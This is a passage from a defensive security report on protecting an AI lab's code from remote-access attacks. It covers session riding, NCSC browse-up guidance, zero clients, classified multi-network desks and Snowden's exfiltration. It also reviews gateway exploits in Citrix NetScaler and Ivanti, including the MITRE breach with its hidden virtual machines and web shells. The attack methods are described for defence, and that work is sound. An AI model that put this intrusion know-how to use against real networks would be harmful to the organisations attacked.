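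Measuring the software that starts a laptop reveals changes to that software, but many attacks don't change it. The British technology trade association techUK (2021) points out that such measurements often leave out third-party drivers and applications, so an attacker who compromises an application may go unnoticed. In its CloudClient research project, the NCSC extended the measurements to all software running on a device. Even then, an approved program with an undiscovered flaw would pass the check.

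Gateways often check for other signs that a laptop is secure, such as whether antivirus software is running. CircleCI's infected laptop could have passed that check, since its antivirus software had not detected the malware.

### Session riding during working hours

A researcher opens her workspace at nine with her hardware key. After she logs in, malware on her laptop sends its own commands through the same connection. They pass the server's user and device checks because they come from her session on her laptop. The security chip signs each request to renew the session because it can't distinguish her requests from the malware's. Attestation succeeds because the malware runs inside an approved program. When the session expires at noon, she logs in again, and the malware regains access.

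Each of these controls checks the login or the device, such as whether the person has the key or whether the laptop belongs to the company. Session riding passes these checks because the researcher does have the key and the laptop does belong to the company. The server cannot verify that the researcher intended a particular command, because its only evidence comes from the compromised laptop.

LastPass's earlier break-in came close to this, although the attacker also used outside VPN services rather than working only from the victim's device. The ICO reports that the attacker could "tailgate" the software developer into the development environment by relying on the developer's own successful login and MFA check. Investigators never found out how the attacker had compromised the laptop, partly because the attacker had concealed their activity and partly because a scheduled system upgrade happened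 at the same time.

Fresh approval, also called step-up authentication, requires the user to confirm a sensitive action during an open session. CircleCI added it for the few employees who kept access to production after the breach. It works well against a thief with a copied token, who can't touch the employee's hardware key. It is weaker against malware on the employee's laptop, because the malware can wait until she expects a request and then submit a different one. For example, she might touch the key to approve her own training job and unknowingly approve the attacker's download.

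Bybit lost a large sum to such a substitution, even though its transfers went through a system built on joint approval. Extra approvers give little protection if they all rely on the same false description of the transaction. The Safe Ecosystem Foundation has since promised to lead an industry effort to make transactions easier to verify.

The approval request should therefore appear on a separate device, such as a company phone, with a description that the server writes. A description like "Release 12 files, 3 megabytes, to an outside address" gives the researcher a chance to notice that something is wrong, which a bare request to confirm her identity does not. An attacker would then have to compromise both devices or hope that she approves without reading.

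An attacker who hijacks a researcher's logged-in session can read files without fresh approval, because a company can't practically require approval for every read. A researcher who opens 200 files a day and takes ten seconds to approve each one would spend about 33 minutes a day on approvals, and would probably stop reading the requests within a week. Approval is better suited to rare acts such as releasing files, creating long-lived credentials or gaining access to another project.

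Companies can at least limit session riding to the hours when the user is present. If the session ends at a fixed time and reopening it requires touching the hardware key, an attacker can use it for perhaps 40 hours a week instead of 168. An idle timer alone is less reliable, because malware can move the mouse. The hours when the user is working are the hardest to monitor, because the attacker's commands are mixed with the user's.

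### The NCSC's objection

The NCSC's *Security architecture anti-patterns* (2019) advises against administering a system from a device that is trusted less than the system itself, a mistake it calls "browse-up". It counts any device used to browse the web or read external email as untrusted, so an administrator who does either in the same environment they use to manage servers is browsing up.

Many companies require administrators to log in to an intermediate server, called a jump box or bastion host, before they reach the machines they manage. The NCSC accepts that a jump box helps with monitoring and reduces the number of services exposed to the outside, but it rejects the idea that a jump box can add trust to a session from an untrusted device. An attacker may have stolen the login details, or malware may hijack a remote desktop or command-line session after the administrator has logged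 in with two-factor authentication, much as criminals hijack online banking sessions.

The objection applies to most remote working setups, because the gateway and the remote workspace are more elaborate jump boxes. The NCSC wrote about administrators, who can change a whole system, and a researcher with access to two repositories can do less damage. But if the aim is to keep code secret, an attacker still has reason to hijack a session that can only read it.

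The NCSC recommends the reverse arrangement, "browse-down", in which the device stays clean and the user does risky things such as web browsing in a separate virtual machine, local or remote. Malware that infects the browsing environment is then above the trusted device in the software stack instead of underneath it, which makes the sensitive session much harder to reach.

The user should connect to the risky environment by pixel streaming, with clipboard and drive sharing turned off, rather than through VS Code, because a compromised server could use VS Code to attack the laptop.

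### Locked-down workstations

A privileged access workstation is a computer that an organisation reserves for sensitive administration. Microsoft's *Configure Privileged Access Workstations* recommends letting only authorised users sign in, allowing only trusted applications to run and blocking internet access. It also recommends disk encryption and a Windows feature that protects stored credentials.

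The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), Australia's cyber intelligence agency, considers a separate physical workstation the most secure way to keep administration apart from ordinary work. Petri's *Why Privileged Access Workstations Are Important* recommends connecting from such a workstation to the target through a gateway. It advises against using a general virtual desktop as the intermediate machine unless the organisation has hardened and isolated it to the same standard.

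These restrictions would have blocked the known ways attackers got in. An approved-software list for administration would leave out a film-streaming program like the one on the LastPass engineer's home computer. It would also stop a developer from running a downloaded investment simulator on the laptop, as happened at Safe. It would presumably also have blocked PTX, a Mac application that CircleCI told its customers to look for among the attacker's files. The developer at Safe could still have run the simulator in a remote workspace, but the malware would have been limited to that workspace's credentials and connections.

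Personal computers can't meet this standard, because the company doesn't control what else runs on them. UKAuthority's *NCSC sounds security warning over use of BYOD* quotes an NCSC researcher who tells organisations to revoke administrator access from staff-owned devices immediately. LastPass eventually took a similar position, banning the use of personal devices for work without explicit approval, and finished giving all employees company-owned mobile devices at the end of 2024.

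Giving everyone a second, locked-down computer is expensive and inconvenient, so organisations usually do this only for a few roles. The UK Department for Work and Pensions' *Privileged Users Security Policy* requires these computers only for its two most dangerous levels of access, the lower of which covers people who control critical data, applications and cloud services. Microsoft's *Securing devices as part of the privileged access story* puts general developers in a much looser category, where they may run any application and visit any website as long as the company manages the device and runs detection software on it.

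That category is too loose for a developer who can open an AI company's most valuable training code. In the hypothetical lab of 200 people, the administrators' dedicated devices should be workstations of this kind. The 110 researchers with private code could each have one locked-down laptop that runs only the connection software and approved tools, with email and browsing in a separate remote session. This follows the NCSC's principle without giving each researcher a second computer.

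### Limiting what a hijacked session can reach

A locked-down laptop is harder to infect, but an attacker may still find a flaw in the connection software. The loss then depends on limits the server enforces, which malware on the laptop can't switch off.

If a lab has 40 megabytes of code split equally among 40 repositories, an attacker who hijacks a remote IDE session with access to all of them can copy everything in seconds. An account limited to two repositories exposes 2 megabytes, or 5% of the code. With pixel streaming and no clipboard, those 2 megabytes fill 1,000 screens, which malware could page through in about 17 minutes at one screen a second. If monitoring software detects the steady paging and ends the session after five minutes, the attacker gets about 1.5% of the code.

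A rate-limited server protects the weights in a similar way. At 400 kilobytes an hour, it releases only 3.2 megabytes in an eight-hour session, though an attacker could still steal an insight that fits on one screen.

In this reply to the NCSC, the company accepts that it can't trust a session from a compromised laptop and plans to limit the loss. This is reasonable for researchers with narrow access, but it doesn't work for an administrator who can change the limits. Administrators should therefore get the dedicated workstations first.

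Server-side limits also have to cover code changes, since Safe's attackers did their damage by altering code. An attacker riding an employee's session at an AI company could add a few lines to a training program that copy data somewhere unexpected. The second person who approves such a change should use a different device and read the version stored on the server, because a compromised laptop can submit a different version from the one it shows its owner.

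## Devices that store nothing in classified networks and on trading floors

The malware in the LastPass, CircleCI and Safe break-ins ran on ordinary computers, which can run almost any program. A zero client connects a monitor, keyboard and mouse to a remote machine. It can't run most programs, including malware, because it has no general-purpose operating system. Government agencies use zero clients and similar devices to protect classified networks. Trading firms use much the same equipment, mostly for other reasons.

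### How a zero client works

Many zero clients use PCoIP (PC over IP), a pixel-streaming protocol from Teradici, which HP later bought. The remote machine compresses and encrypts the screen image, and a dedicated chip in the zero client decodes it. According to HP's *Introducing your zero client*, devices with its Tera2 chips have no general-purpose processor, local data storage or application operating system.

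A zero client still stores its firmware, the built-in software that operates the chip, and settings such as the address of the company's servers, even when the power is off. Teradici's *What is a PCoIP Zero Client?* claims only that the device stores no user data. Dell lists "client-side caching" among the features of one range. The cached pieces of the image are presumably held in memory that is erased when the power goes off, but a buyer should ask the maker to confirm this.

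Staff often log in with a smart card. A researcher puts her card in the zero client's reader and types a PIN. The card signs the login system's challenge, as a hardware security key does, and the connection broker opens her workspace. Companies can set the session to lock when she removes the card. Her programs keep running on the server, and she can return to them by inserting the card at another desk.

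Administrators usually configure the devices from a central management server. They can use it to install new firmware, choose which servers the devices connect to and block certain types of USB device. Teradici provides a separate management console for organisations with many zero clients (Teradici, 2019).

A zero client works only with remote machines that support its protocol. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says any device with the Tera2 chipset and recent enough firmware can connect to its virtual desktops, and that over 30 manufacturers make such devices. A company that switches protocols may have to replace all its zero clients.

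### What an attacker can still target

AWS describes zero clients as having no operating system, but they still run firmware, which can have flaws. A malicious server might exploit a flaw in the way the device decodes images. This attack is much harder than getting someone to install a malicious editor extension, because the attacker has to write code for an unusual chip. The attack would also be hard to detect, since the company can't run its usual security software on the device. Before buying, a company should check that the device accepts only firmware signed by the maker and find out how long the maker will keep fixing flaws.

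Blocking USB storage on a thin client keeps users from copying files to a memory stick, but it doesn't stop a malicious device that identifies itself as a keyboard and types commands into the session. The company can allow only specific models of keyboard and mouse, but a malicious device can imitate those too, so sensitive rooms also need physical locks on unused ports.

An attacker who takes over the management server could change every zero client at once, for example by turning USB storage back on or sending staff to a fake login server. The management server therefore needs the same protection as the rest of the administration layer. Each device also has its own settings, and Amulet Hotkey's *DXZC-AM User manual* tells buyers to change the default password. If the default is left in place, someone at the desk may be able to undo the central restrictions.

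The encryption ends at the zero client, which sends an ordinary video signal to the monitor. Someone who gets to the desk can fit a small recorder to the video cable to copy the picture exactly, and a similar one to the keyboard cable to capture passwords and PINs. They could also tamper with the monitor's firmware. These attacks require a visit to the desk, so they are far harder in a guarded building than in a rented flat.

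The network cable carries encrypted data, but an attacker could still interrupt or measure the traffic. ClearCube's *PCoIP System User's Guide* describes connecting the zero client directly to its host, which keeps display traffic off the shared network. This is practical when both are in the same building.

A zero client makes session riding from the endpoint much harder because malware has almost nowhere to run on the device. It doesn't protect the remote workspace, where a poisoned package can still read every file the researcher can.

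### Several classified networks on one desk

The US military runs separate networks for different levels of secrecy. ClearCube's *How to Access SIPR and NIPR from One Workstation* lists NIPRNet for unclassified work, SIPRNet for Secret material and JWICS for Top Secret. An analyst who needed all three traditionally had three computers, each with its own monitor and keyboard.

Agencies have used thin clients to reduce this clutter for about 20 years. *Intelligence Agency Thinks Thin* (Chen, 2006) reported that the US Defense Intelligence Agency was moving thousands of analysts to thin clients that could show classified and unclassified networks on one desk. According to AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, the thin clients connected to a server running Trusted Solaris. This operating system labels files and programs with a security level and prevents programs at different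 levels from freely exchanging data.

Equipment of this sort is called a cross-domain solution. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2025) explains that it securely connects networks with different security policies and levels of trust. An access solution lets a person view several networks from one place. A transfer solution checks data and then moves it between networks, much as the outbox service described earlier does for files leaving a workspace.

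The designs differ mainly in where they separate the networks. The Trusted Thin Client separates them on a server called the distribution console. GCN's *TCS thin client SABI-certified* (2008) describes a user with one keyboard, monitor and thin client, which connects to the various networks through the console. Forcepoint, which later sold the product, says the console has a separate physical connection for each network and gives each connection a classification level. Security software prevents data from crossing between levels.

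Separate network connections reduce the chance of a wiring or routing mistake, but they all lead into the same console. An attacker who takes control of the console's operating system might be able to pass data between the networks. Everfox, which now sells the product, claims in *Access multiple classified networks* that the system can grow to more than 60 networks and 100,000 users, so a serious flaw could affect a very large organisation.

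SecureView, developed by the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), gives each network its own virtual machine on the user's computer and uses a hypervisor to keep the virtual machines apart. AFRL says some sites have more than 30 networks on one workstation. AFRL's *Secure, Cost Effective Access to Multiple Independent Levels of Security* describes a central server that installs and manages the virtual machines. To cross between networks, an attacker would need a flaw in the hypervisor or control of that server.

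Other products keep a separate computer or client for each network and share only the screen and keyboard. ClearCube sells a workstation that combines a keyboard-video-mouse (KVM) switch with up to eight clients. The user presses a button to choose which client receives the keystrokes. A secure KVM switch must prevent the shared keyboard from carrying data between clients, for instance by letting signals flow only from the keyboard to the client.

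Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group built a device that combines the video outputs of several isolated computers on one screen. The group's paper, *Cross Domain Desktop Compositor*, argues that existing systems for merging several networks are so complex that they are untrustworthy or difficult to evaluate. The group was promoting its own alternative, but the argument is sound, because an evaluator can check a device that only arranges pictures and directs keystrokes more thoroughly than a hypervisor or a whole operating system.

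All these designs prevent data from moving between networks through the equipment, but an analyst can still read a Secret document on one side of the screen and type it into an unclassified email on the other.

#### Classified work from home

The US government also allows some classified work outside its buildings. AFRL (2022) describes a version of SecureView that gives staff access to SIPRNet from home. It combines SecureView with the National Security Agency's Commercial Solutions for Classified programme, which lets agencies protect classified data with approved commercial products. The programme requires two independent layers of encryption for a device connecting from outside, so an attacker who finds a flaw in one layer still has to break the other.

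Two layers of encryption protect the connection, but the device still shows Secret documents in someone's home, so the user has to prevent other people from seeing the screen or tampering with the computer. For home access, AFRL uses a computer with a hypervisor instead of a zero client. It supplies SecureView on laptops, which have their own screen and battery and can run the encryption software.

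### Trading floors

A trader may use four or more monitors and a powerful workstation. On many trading floors the monitors stay on the desk, but the workstation is in a machine room elsewhere in the building. The simplest way to connect them is a KVM extender, a pair of boxes that carries the video signal to the desk and the keyboard and mouse signals back. It needs no software on the workstation and adds very little delay, but basic models need a dedicated cable to each desk.

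A display protocol can use the building's ordinary network instead. A trading firm fits a PCoIP host card in each workstation, and the card compresses the picture on its own chip, leaving the main processor free for trading software. A zero client on the desk decodes the picture. Dell sells a workstation-class zero client that supports four monitors and USB devices over a standard network.

The firm's main benefits are a cooler, quieter trading floor and more desk space, rather than secrecy. If 500 workstations each use 200 watts on average, together they release 100 kilowatts of heat on the floor, about as much as 50 two-kilowatt heaters. Dell gives typical power use of under 6 watts for one of its zero clients, so 500 of them would release less than 3 kilowatts. The workstations still produce as much heat as before, but in a room designed to remove it.

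Moving staff is faster too. If 100 traders change desks over a weekend, administrators can reassign their connections without carrying or rewiring any workstations. When a workstation fails during trading hours, the broker can connect the trader to a spare one while a technician repairs the original in the machine room. But the firm also depends more on its network and broker, and a fault in either can stop work at many desks at once.

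Keeping files off the desk is a useful side effect of zero clients, but a firm that bought them for cooling and reliability may have left USB storage enabled or let traders browse the web in the same session as their trading software. An AI company therefore shouldn't treat their use on trading floors as evidence that they protect secrets well. Trading floors do show that demanding users can work all day on remote machines, at least when those machines are in the same building.

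### What Snowden's case shows about authorised users

In 2013 Edward Snowden gave journalists classified documents that he had copied from the National Security Agency (NSA). He had worked as a contract systems administrator at its site in Hawaii, which was then replacing desktop computers with thin clients.

In an early report quoted in beSpacific's *NBC Reports*, NBC News said that Snowden reached NSA servers from a "thin client" and needed only a few thumb drives to take documents. The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016), however, says that in late August 2012 he asked for a "thin-on-thick" machine, an ordinary desktop computer that staff used only to run a virtual one. The NSA used this arrangement to avoid buying new devices and to make use of desktop computers it had recently bought. Such machines were common in Hawaii, so he didn't need special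 approval.

The committee says this setup created a loophole that Snowden exploited. The declassified version omits exactly how, but its notes cite an NSA document on the purpose of a working CD-ROM and USB drive. In spring 2013 Snowden moved to a new job at another NSA building, where his desk had no thin-on-thick machine. If he then drove 20 minutes back to his old desk after hours to remove documents, as the committee says, the type of device made a real difference.

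The committee's staff didn't interview Snowden or his colleagues, and relied partly on officials who had read reports of interviews with them. The Intercept's *Newly Declassified House Intel Report on Snowden Is Rifled With Obvious Falsehoods* (2016) reports that Snowden and other critics vehemently dispute the committee's conclusions. The details about Snowden's computers rest largely on NSA records and seem more reliable than the committee's judgements about his character and motives.

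A true zero client with USB storage blocked would probably have closed that route at his old desk, but it would not have stopped him from collecting the documents. The committee says he used two ordinary download tools, which the NSA made available to administrators, and wrote simple scripts to fetch web pages in bulk. He then saved the files to his personal network drive. All of this happened on servers, where the design of the endpoint makes little difference.

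Monitoring didn't catch Snowden's copying because his job involved moving large numbers of files between servers. GBH's *Officials* (2013) quotes an official who said people had observed him moving documents, "but it was his job". The NSA's main network had no connection to the internet, but Nextgov's *How Snowden exploited NSA IT security gaps* (2013) reports that he was allowed to carry data between the two. A fellow administrator asked Snowden why his network drive was unusually full, but he gave an explanation that fitted his work.

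An AI company has the same problem when an administrator moves code repositories to a new server, because the logs look much like those of a theft. It helps if an automated service does the copying after a second person approves the list of files. The service can write only to the new server, so the administrator never needs a personal copy. The company can then treat any large collection of files in someone's own folder as suspicious, even if that person often handles big transfers.

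Snowden may also have used other people's access. MPR News' *NSA* (2014) describes an NSA memo that suggests he tricked at least one co-worker and copied that person's password. Snowden has denied stealing passwords or tricking colleagues into sharing them. Smart cards make this kind of copying much harder, though a trusting colleague can still hand over a card and its PIN or log in for someone else.

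### What an AI lab can use

Zero clients fit an AI lab best in a guarded office with fixed desks and wired connections. In the hypothetical lab of 200 people, the 12 staff who can work directly with the weights already use a guarded room. The lab could put only zero clients, monitors and keyboards in that room and lock the host computers in the room next door, with a direct cable to each desk. The staff could then run any approved code without physical access to the hosts' USB ports or drives.

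Researchers who use both private code and the open internet could have a separate thin client for each, with a secure KVM switch to move between them. This setup is easier to check than software designed for dozens of classified networks, which a lab with two or three classes of workspace doesn't need. It also follows the NCSC's advice to keep risky browsing away from sensitive work.

Zero clients are less suited to working from home. They can connect over the internet, but the lab can't guard the desk and cables in an employee's home, and a slow connection delays the response to every keystroke. They are even less suited to travel, because most need a separate monitor and a power socket.

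A researcher's tools run in the remote workspace, so she can use a new training library without any change to the zero client. In a classified network, software approval is usually the slow part. A lab that copied those approval procedures would delay researchers who install new packages every week, whatever device they used. New hardware is more difficult to add than new software. Teradici presents the zero client's lack of device drivers as an advantage, but a researcher who wants to connect a robot or test a phone may need a different computer as a result.

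A locked-down Chromebook is a compromise between a zero client and a laptop. It checks its system software for changes at startup and runs websites in a sandbox. Administrators can block other programs, allow only approved browser extensions and have the device delete the user's local data at logout. Staff can use it in a hotel, but it has far more software than a zero client, and an attacker could still get in through a browser flaw.

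| | Zero client | Locked-down Chromebook or similar | Managed laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software on the device | Firmware for a display protocol | Browser and a few approved apps | Most desktop programs, unless the company restricts them |
| What remains after shutdown | Firmware and connection settings | Encrypted browser data, unless the company has it deleted at logout | Encrypted files, caches and credentials |
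| Most likely way in for malware | Firmware flaw or management server | Malicious extension or browser flaw | Malicious program, package or extension |
| Ways to reach the workspace | Pixel streaming | Pixel streaming, browser-based editor or SSH | Any method |
| Local hardware | Only USB devices that the firmware or host supports | Common accessories | Almost anything |
| Use at home and while travelling | Possible at home, impractical on the road | Good with an internet connection | Good, with some offline work |
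| Best use in an AI lab | Guarded rooms and fixed desks for the most sensitive work | Private code outside the office | Remote IDEs, special hardware and less sensitive work |

The locked-down laptop suggested earlier for the lab's 110 researchers falls between the last two columns. It can run a remote IDE, but the company has to maintain a strict list of approved programs to get protection close to a Chromebook's. The Chromebook is the better choice for researchers who are happy with a browser-based editor or a virtual desktop, because the company has fewer restrictions to maintain. Researchers who need a remote IDE should keep the locked-down laptop and use the zero clients in the office when they work on the most valuable code.

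## Securing the gateway that lets staff in

Zero clients and locked-down laptops make each researcher's session harder to attack, but everyone's sessions pass through the gateway. An attacker who controls it can copy session tokens as people log in, read whatever traffic the gateway decrypts and open their own connections to the internal network, all without infecting a laptop.

### Why states attack gateways

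An ordinary gateway has to be reachable from the internet, so strangers can find it and probe it. According to Help Net Security's *NetScaler zero-day exploitation escalates into mass attacks (CVE-2026-88771)* (2026), the scanning company Censys found about 42,000 machines exposed to the internet that were running Citrix's NetScaler Gateway or its sister product, NetScaler ADC. An attacker who finds a flaw in NetScaler can try it on thousands of organisations.

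The gateway also handles every remote login. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, quotes the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) as saying that devices at the edge of a network attract attackers because of their "extensive reach into an organization's network" and their links to identity systems.

Many gateways are appliances that run the maker's closed-source software, and companies often can't install the detection software they use on their laptops and servers. Intruders can therefore go unnoticed for a long time, and if they have full control of the device, they can also delete its logs.

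This suits spies, who usually want to stay for months. Help Net Security's *Citrix NetScaler RCE zero-days exploited globally for weeks (CVE-2026-88771, CVE-2026-88772)* (2026) quotes a researcher at the security company Tenable on seven years of activity against NetScaler. About two-thirds involved advanced persistent threat groups, which are skilled, patient attackers who usually work for a state, and the other third involved ransomware groups and their affiliates. The count presumably leaves out attacks that nobody could attribute.

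### Gateway flaws that attackers have used

Attackers exploited several NetScaler flaws in the late summer of 2026. *Recent Citrix NetScaler Vulnerability Exploited in the Wild* (Kovacs, 2026) reported in August that they were using one to install web shells, small programs that let an attacker run commands on a web server. *Critical NetScaler Vulnerability Exploited in Attacks* (Arghire, 2026) described another that let them bypass the login. On 27 September, Citrix fixed eight more flaws. Attackers had already used two of them as zero-days, meaning before a fix existed.

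About a week later, attackers had a new zero-day that worked even on fully patched gateways, according to *Exploitation of Citrix NetScaler Zero-Day Hits Appliances Patched Days Earlier* (Kovacs, 2026). On 8 October, Citrix announced another critical flaw, according to *CISA calls on Citrix NetScaler customers to patch as new flaws disclosed* (Jones, 2026). It affects gateways that use SAML, a common standard for single sign-on, and CISA urged customers to patch it the next day.

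The table sets the exploited flaws beside two earlier cases. Each flaw has a CVE number, which identifies it in a public catalogue.

| When attackers used it | Gateway and flaw | What it gave them | Who used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Citrix NetScaler, CVE-2023-4966 ("CitrixBleed") | Session tokens of logged-in users | Criminals: the LockBit ransomware group, according to Denis Calderone of the security company Suzu Labs |
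| From December 2023 | Ivanti Connect Secure, CVE-2023-46805 with CVE-2024-21887 | Entry to the network without passing MFA | A state: a group that Mandiant calls UNC5221 and links to China |
| August 2026 | Citrix NetScaler, CVE-2026-8452 | Web shells on the gateway | Not identified |
| From 3 September 2026 or earlier | Citrix NetScaler, CVE-2026-19490 | A way around the login | Not identified |
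| From 3 September 2026 or earlier | Citrix NetScaler, CVE-2026-88772 | Full control of the gateway | Probably a state, according to Mandiant |
| From September 2026 | Citrix NetScaler, CVE-2026-88771 | Full control of the gateway | Not identified at first, then many opportunistic attackers |
| Around the start of October 2026 | Citrix NetScaler, CVE-2026-88779 | A new way to attack fully patched gateways | Not identified |

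The attackers marked "not identified" could be spies or criminals. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher, thought a state-aligned group was probably behind the September zero-day attacks because the attackers seemed well resourced and interested in espionage. He was judging from their methods, which is weaker evidence than an investigation inside a victim's network.

### How targeted spying turned into mass attacks

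Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, investigated such networks. Help Net Security's *Suspected state-sponsored hackers exploited NetScaler zero-day since early September (CVE-2026-88772)* (2026) reports that Mandiant and Google's threat researchers know of dozens of affected organisations in North America and Europe. SC Media's *2 new forms of malware exploited Citrix Netscaler devices* reports that the attacks began by 3 September, at least 24 days before Citrix released a fix.

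The attackers took full control of the gateway and disguised a web shell as a software package. The shell answered their commands with fake "page not found" errors, which made the traffic look harmless. A second tool passed their connections through the gateway into the internal network. In at least one intrusion, they then stole credentials and reached other systems.

CVE-2026-88771 was easier to exploit because it affected gateways with default settings. The Dutch National Cyber Security Centre warned that it gave attackers full control of the gateway and direct access to the network behind it. After the fix came out, the security company watchTowr published code that demonstrated the flaw. Within minutes, decoy systems run by another company, Lupovis, recorded attacks. By 29 September, two days after the fix, attackers were scanning the whole internet for unpatched gateways, and Beaumont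 estimated that fewer than 10% of exposed machines had the fix.

An AI company has to plan for attacks both before and after a gateway flaw becomes public. A state may attack weeks before, when there is no patch to install. Afterward, less skilled attackers will try every gateway they can find, but a company that patches within hours should avoid most of these attacks.

### Why patching didn't log out the CitrixBleed thieves

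CitrixBleed let attackers steal session tokens without taking over the gateway. A gateway keeps logged-in users' tokens in its memory, along with the data it uses to answer requests. The flaw made NetScaler use the wrong length for certain answers, so it also sent whatever came next in memory. Anyone on the internet could trigger this, and the extra data sometimes contained a valid token, which could belong to any logged-in user.

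As in the CircleCI breach, a stolen token got the attacker past both the password and MFA. Patching the gateway stopped further leaks but didn't cancel the tokens attackers already had, so they stayed logged in until the session expired or somebody ended it.

The company has to patch the gateway first, then end every session, including those users have opened on internal systems through the gateway. If it ends the sessions before patching, staff log back in and the flaw can leak their new tokens. Calderone told SC Media that after the patch for CitrixBleed came out, LockBit used the same class of flaw against the Chinese bank ICBC, the aircraft maker Boeing and the port operator DP World.

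If all 200 people in the hypothetical lab have to log in again and each takes two minutes, the lab loses less than seven hours of staff time. That is a small enough loss that the lab can end all sessions after every security update to the gateway, without waiting for evidence that somebody stole a token.

### The breach of MITRE's research network

MITRE is an American non-profit that runs research centres for the US government and maintains ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques. MITRE (2024) describes its NERVE network as an unclassified, collaborative system that provides storage, computing and networking for research and prototyping, which made it quite similar to an AI company's remote workspaces. Users connected to NERVE through Ivanti Connect Secure, a gateway that puts a remote device onto the internal network.

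SecurityWeek's *MITRE Hack* dates the first sign of the intrusion to 31 December 2023. The attackers combined two zero-days in the Ivanti gateway, one to get past the login check and the other to run commands on the device. On 4 January they began exploring NERVE. They used hijacked credentials to log in to several accounts by remote desktop, then looked through users' bookmarks and shared files to learn how the network was organised.

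The attackers also took over the gateway sessions of users who had already logged in. This got them past MFA and into the VMware systems that ran NERVE's virtual machines (Crumpton and Clancy, *Infiltrating Defenses*, 2024). There they used a compromised administrator account, and by 5 January they controlled the virtualization layer, beneath the operating systems that researchers used.

On 7 January the attackers installed a backdoor named BRICKSTORM and a web shell named BEEFLUSH. They also used a built-in VMware service account to create their own virtual machines on the hypervisors. VMware's central console, vCenter, didn't list these machines because they hadn't been created through it. Each machine had one network connection to the internet and another to the administrators' network. The attackers changed a startup script so that the hypervisor would relaunch the hidden machines after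 a restart.

The Ivanti flaws became public on 10 January. The next day the attackers installed another web shell and began preparing to steal data, which they copied out on 19 January. Ivanti released proper patches only in late January. From mid-February to mid-March the attackers kept their access and tried unsuccessfully to reach other MITRE resources. MITRE discovered the intrusion in April, at least ten weeks after the theft.

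MITRE took NERVE offline and found no indication that the attackers had reached its main corporate network or its partners' systems. It said the evidence overlapped with what Mandiant had published about UNC5221, and it blamed a Chinese nation-state adversary when it closed its investigation.

Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, said the same attacker had compromised more than 1,700 organisations through Ivanti's product that January. CISA was also a victim of attacks on Ivanti devices, according to SecurityWeek. Clancy said MITRE had taken every step that Ivanti and the US government recommended, but that these steps "were clearly not enough". He called for stronger checks than MFA alone and for micro-segmentation, which divides a network into small zones and limits traffic between them.

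### Giving strangers less to attack

A company can remove the gateway's public listener, the part that accepts connections from the internet. In a common design, a small program inside the company's network opens an outgoing connection to a relay. The researcher's laptop connects to the same relay, which joins the two connections. The company's firewall can then refuse all incoming traffic.

The relay still faces the internet. A provider usually runs it for many customers, which makes patching easier for the company but means that one flaw could affect all of them. TechCentral.ie's *Citrix urges immediate upgrades of NetScaler amid widespread exploitation attempts* reports that in September 2026 Citrix upgraded the gateway services it runs itself, while customers with their own NetScalers had to install the fixes. A company can rely less on the provider's security by encrypting each session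 from the laptop to the workspace, so the relay can't read it.

Without a public listener, MITRE's Ivanti gateway couldn't have received requests directly from the internet, so the attackers would first have had to break into a relay or a user's laptop. This would probably have prevented the break-in, though a well-funded state group could have looked for another way in.

An identity-aware proxy limits what a successful login can reach. A traditional gateway puts the laptop onto a network, where it can try to contact many machines. The proxy instead connects the laptop to one application at a time and checks the user, the device and the company's rules at each request. For example, it could let a researcher reach her own workspace but refuse a connection to vCenter, even if she has its address and a valid password.

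The proxy usually faces the internet too, so it can have the same kinds of flaws as other gateways. Buyers also need to know which components a product uses. Help Net Security reports that the September flaws affected hybrid setups of Secure Private Access, Citrix's product for accessing individual applications, because those setups used NetScaler.

If MITRE had used an identity-aware proxy with a similar flaw, the attackers could still have taken it over and ignored its rules. A firewall that let the proxy contact only a few applications would have made it much harder to reach the VMware systems from there. As with the workspaces, the firewall has to run on different equipment from the proxy.

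### A second check behind the gateway

The workspace can check the researcher's identity itself instead of relying on the gateway to do it. With SSH, for example, the laptop opens an encrypted connection that passes through the gateway and ends at the workspace. The researcher touches her hardware key to sign the login request, and the workspace verifies the signature. An attacker who controls the gateway can block the connection or measure its traffic, but can't read the traffic or sign in as her. This holds only if the laptop already has the workspace's public key, because otherwise the attacker could pose as the workspace.

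The second check has to be independent of the first. In some setups the gateway also signs statements that other systems accept as proof of identity, such as "this is Alice, and she has passed MFA". An attacker who takes over that gateway may be able to sign such statements for any user and so get into every system that accepts them. Two logins that rely on the same single sign-on session have a similar weakness. The company should therefore keep the identity system off the gateway and require a new hardware-key signature at the workspace.

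At MITRE, a second authentication check on the VMware systems would have made the hijacked gateway sessions much less useful. But the attackers also had a compromised administrator account and used a service account. An automated service can't touch a hardware key, so MITRE would also have needed a network rule that let only dedicated administration workstations contact vCenter and the hypervisors. Together, these measures would have helped more than any others once the attackers were inside the gateway, and might have confined them to ordinary research accounts.

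An outbound firewall, like the one recommended for workspaces, would have helped too. The hidden virtual machines needed an internet connection to receive the attackers' commands. If the firewall had blocked that connection and raised an alert, MITRE might have found the machines in January.

### Patching quickly and knowing when to disconnect

Fast patching would have done little for MITRE, because the attackers took the data before Ivanti had released patches. Ivanti offered temporary protective measures when the flaws became public on 10 January, but by then the attackers had been inside for ten days. Ending every gateway session that day would have cut off any sessions they had hijacked, but not removed the backdoor they had installed three days earlier.

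Installing fixes quickly matters more against the attackers who come later. According to Verizon's 2026 data breach report, organisations took a median of 43 days to fully fix flaws that attackers were known to be using. Suppose a state had begun attacking a company through CVE-2026-88772 on 3 September. The attackers would have had 67 days to get in if the company took 43 days to install the fix, and 27 days if it took three. Both figures include the 24 days before the fix was available.

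A company can shorten the earlier period only by learning of the attacks and disconnecting the gateway or turning off the vulnerable feature. TechCentral.ie reports that on Saturday 26 September 2026, before Citrix had published any guidance, security companies and officials phoned organisations to tell them to disconnect their NetScalers at once. CVE-2026-88772 affected only gateways that used DTLS, a protocol for encrypting traffic such as live video, so companies that had already turned DTLS off were safe from that flaw.

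Disconnecting the gateway stops remote work, so staff may hesitate to do it without a manager's approval. The company should decide in advance who can order it on a weekend, and allow that person to act on a credible warning alone. The company can also reduce the number of possible flaws in the gateway by turning off features it doesn't need. If it uses NetScaler only for virtual desktops, for instance, it can disable the other functions during installation.

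### Finding and removing intruders

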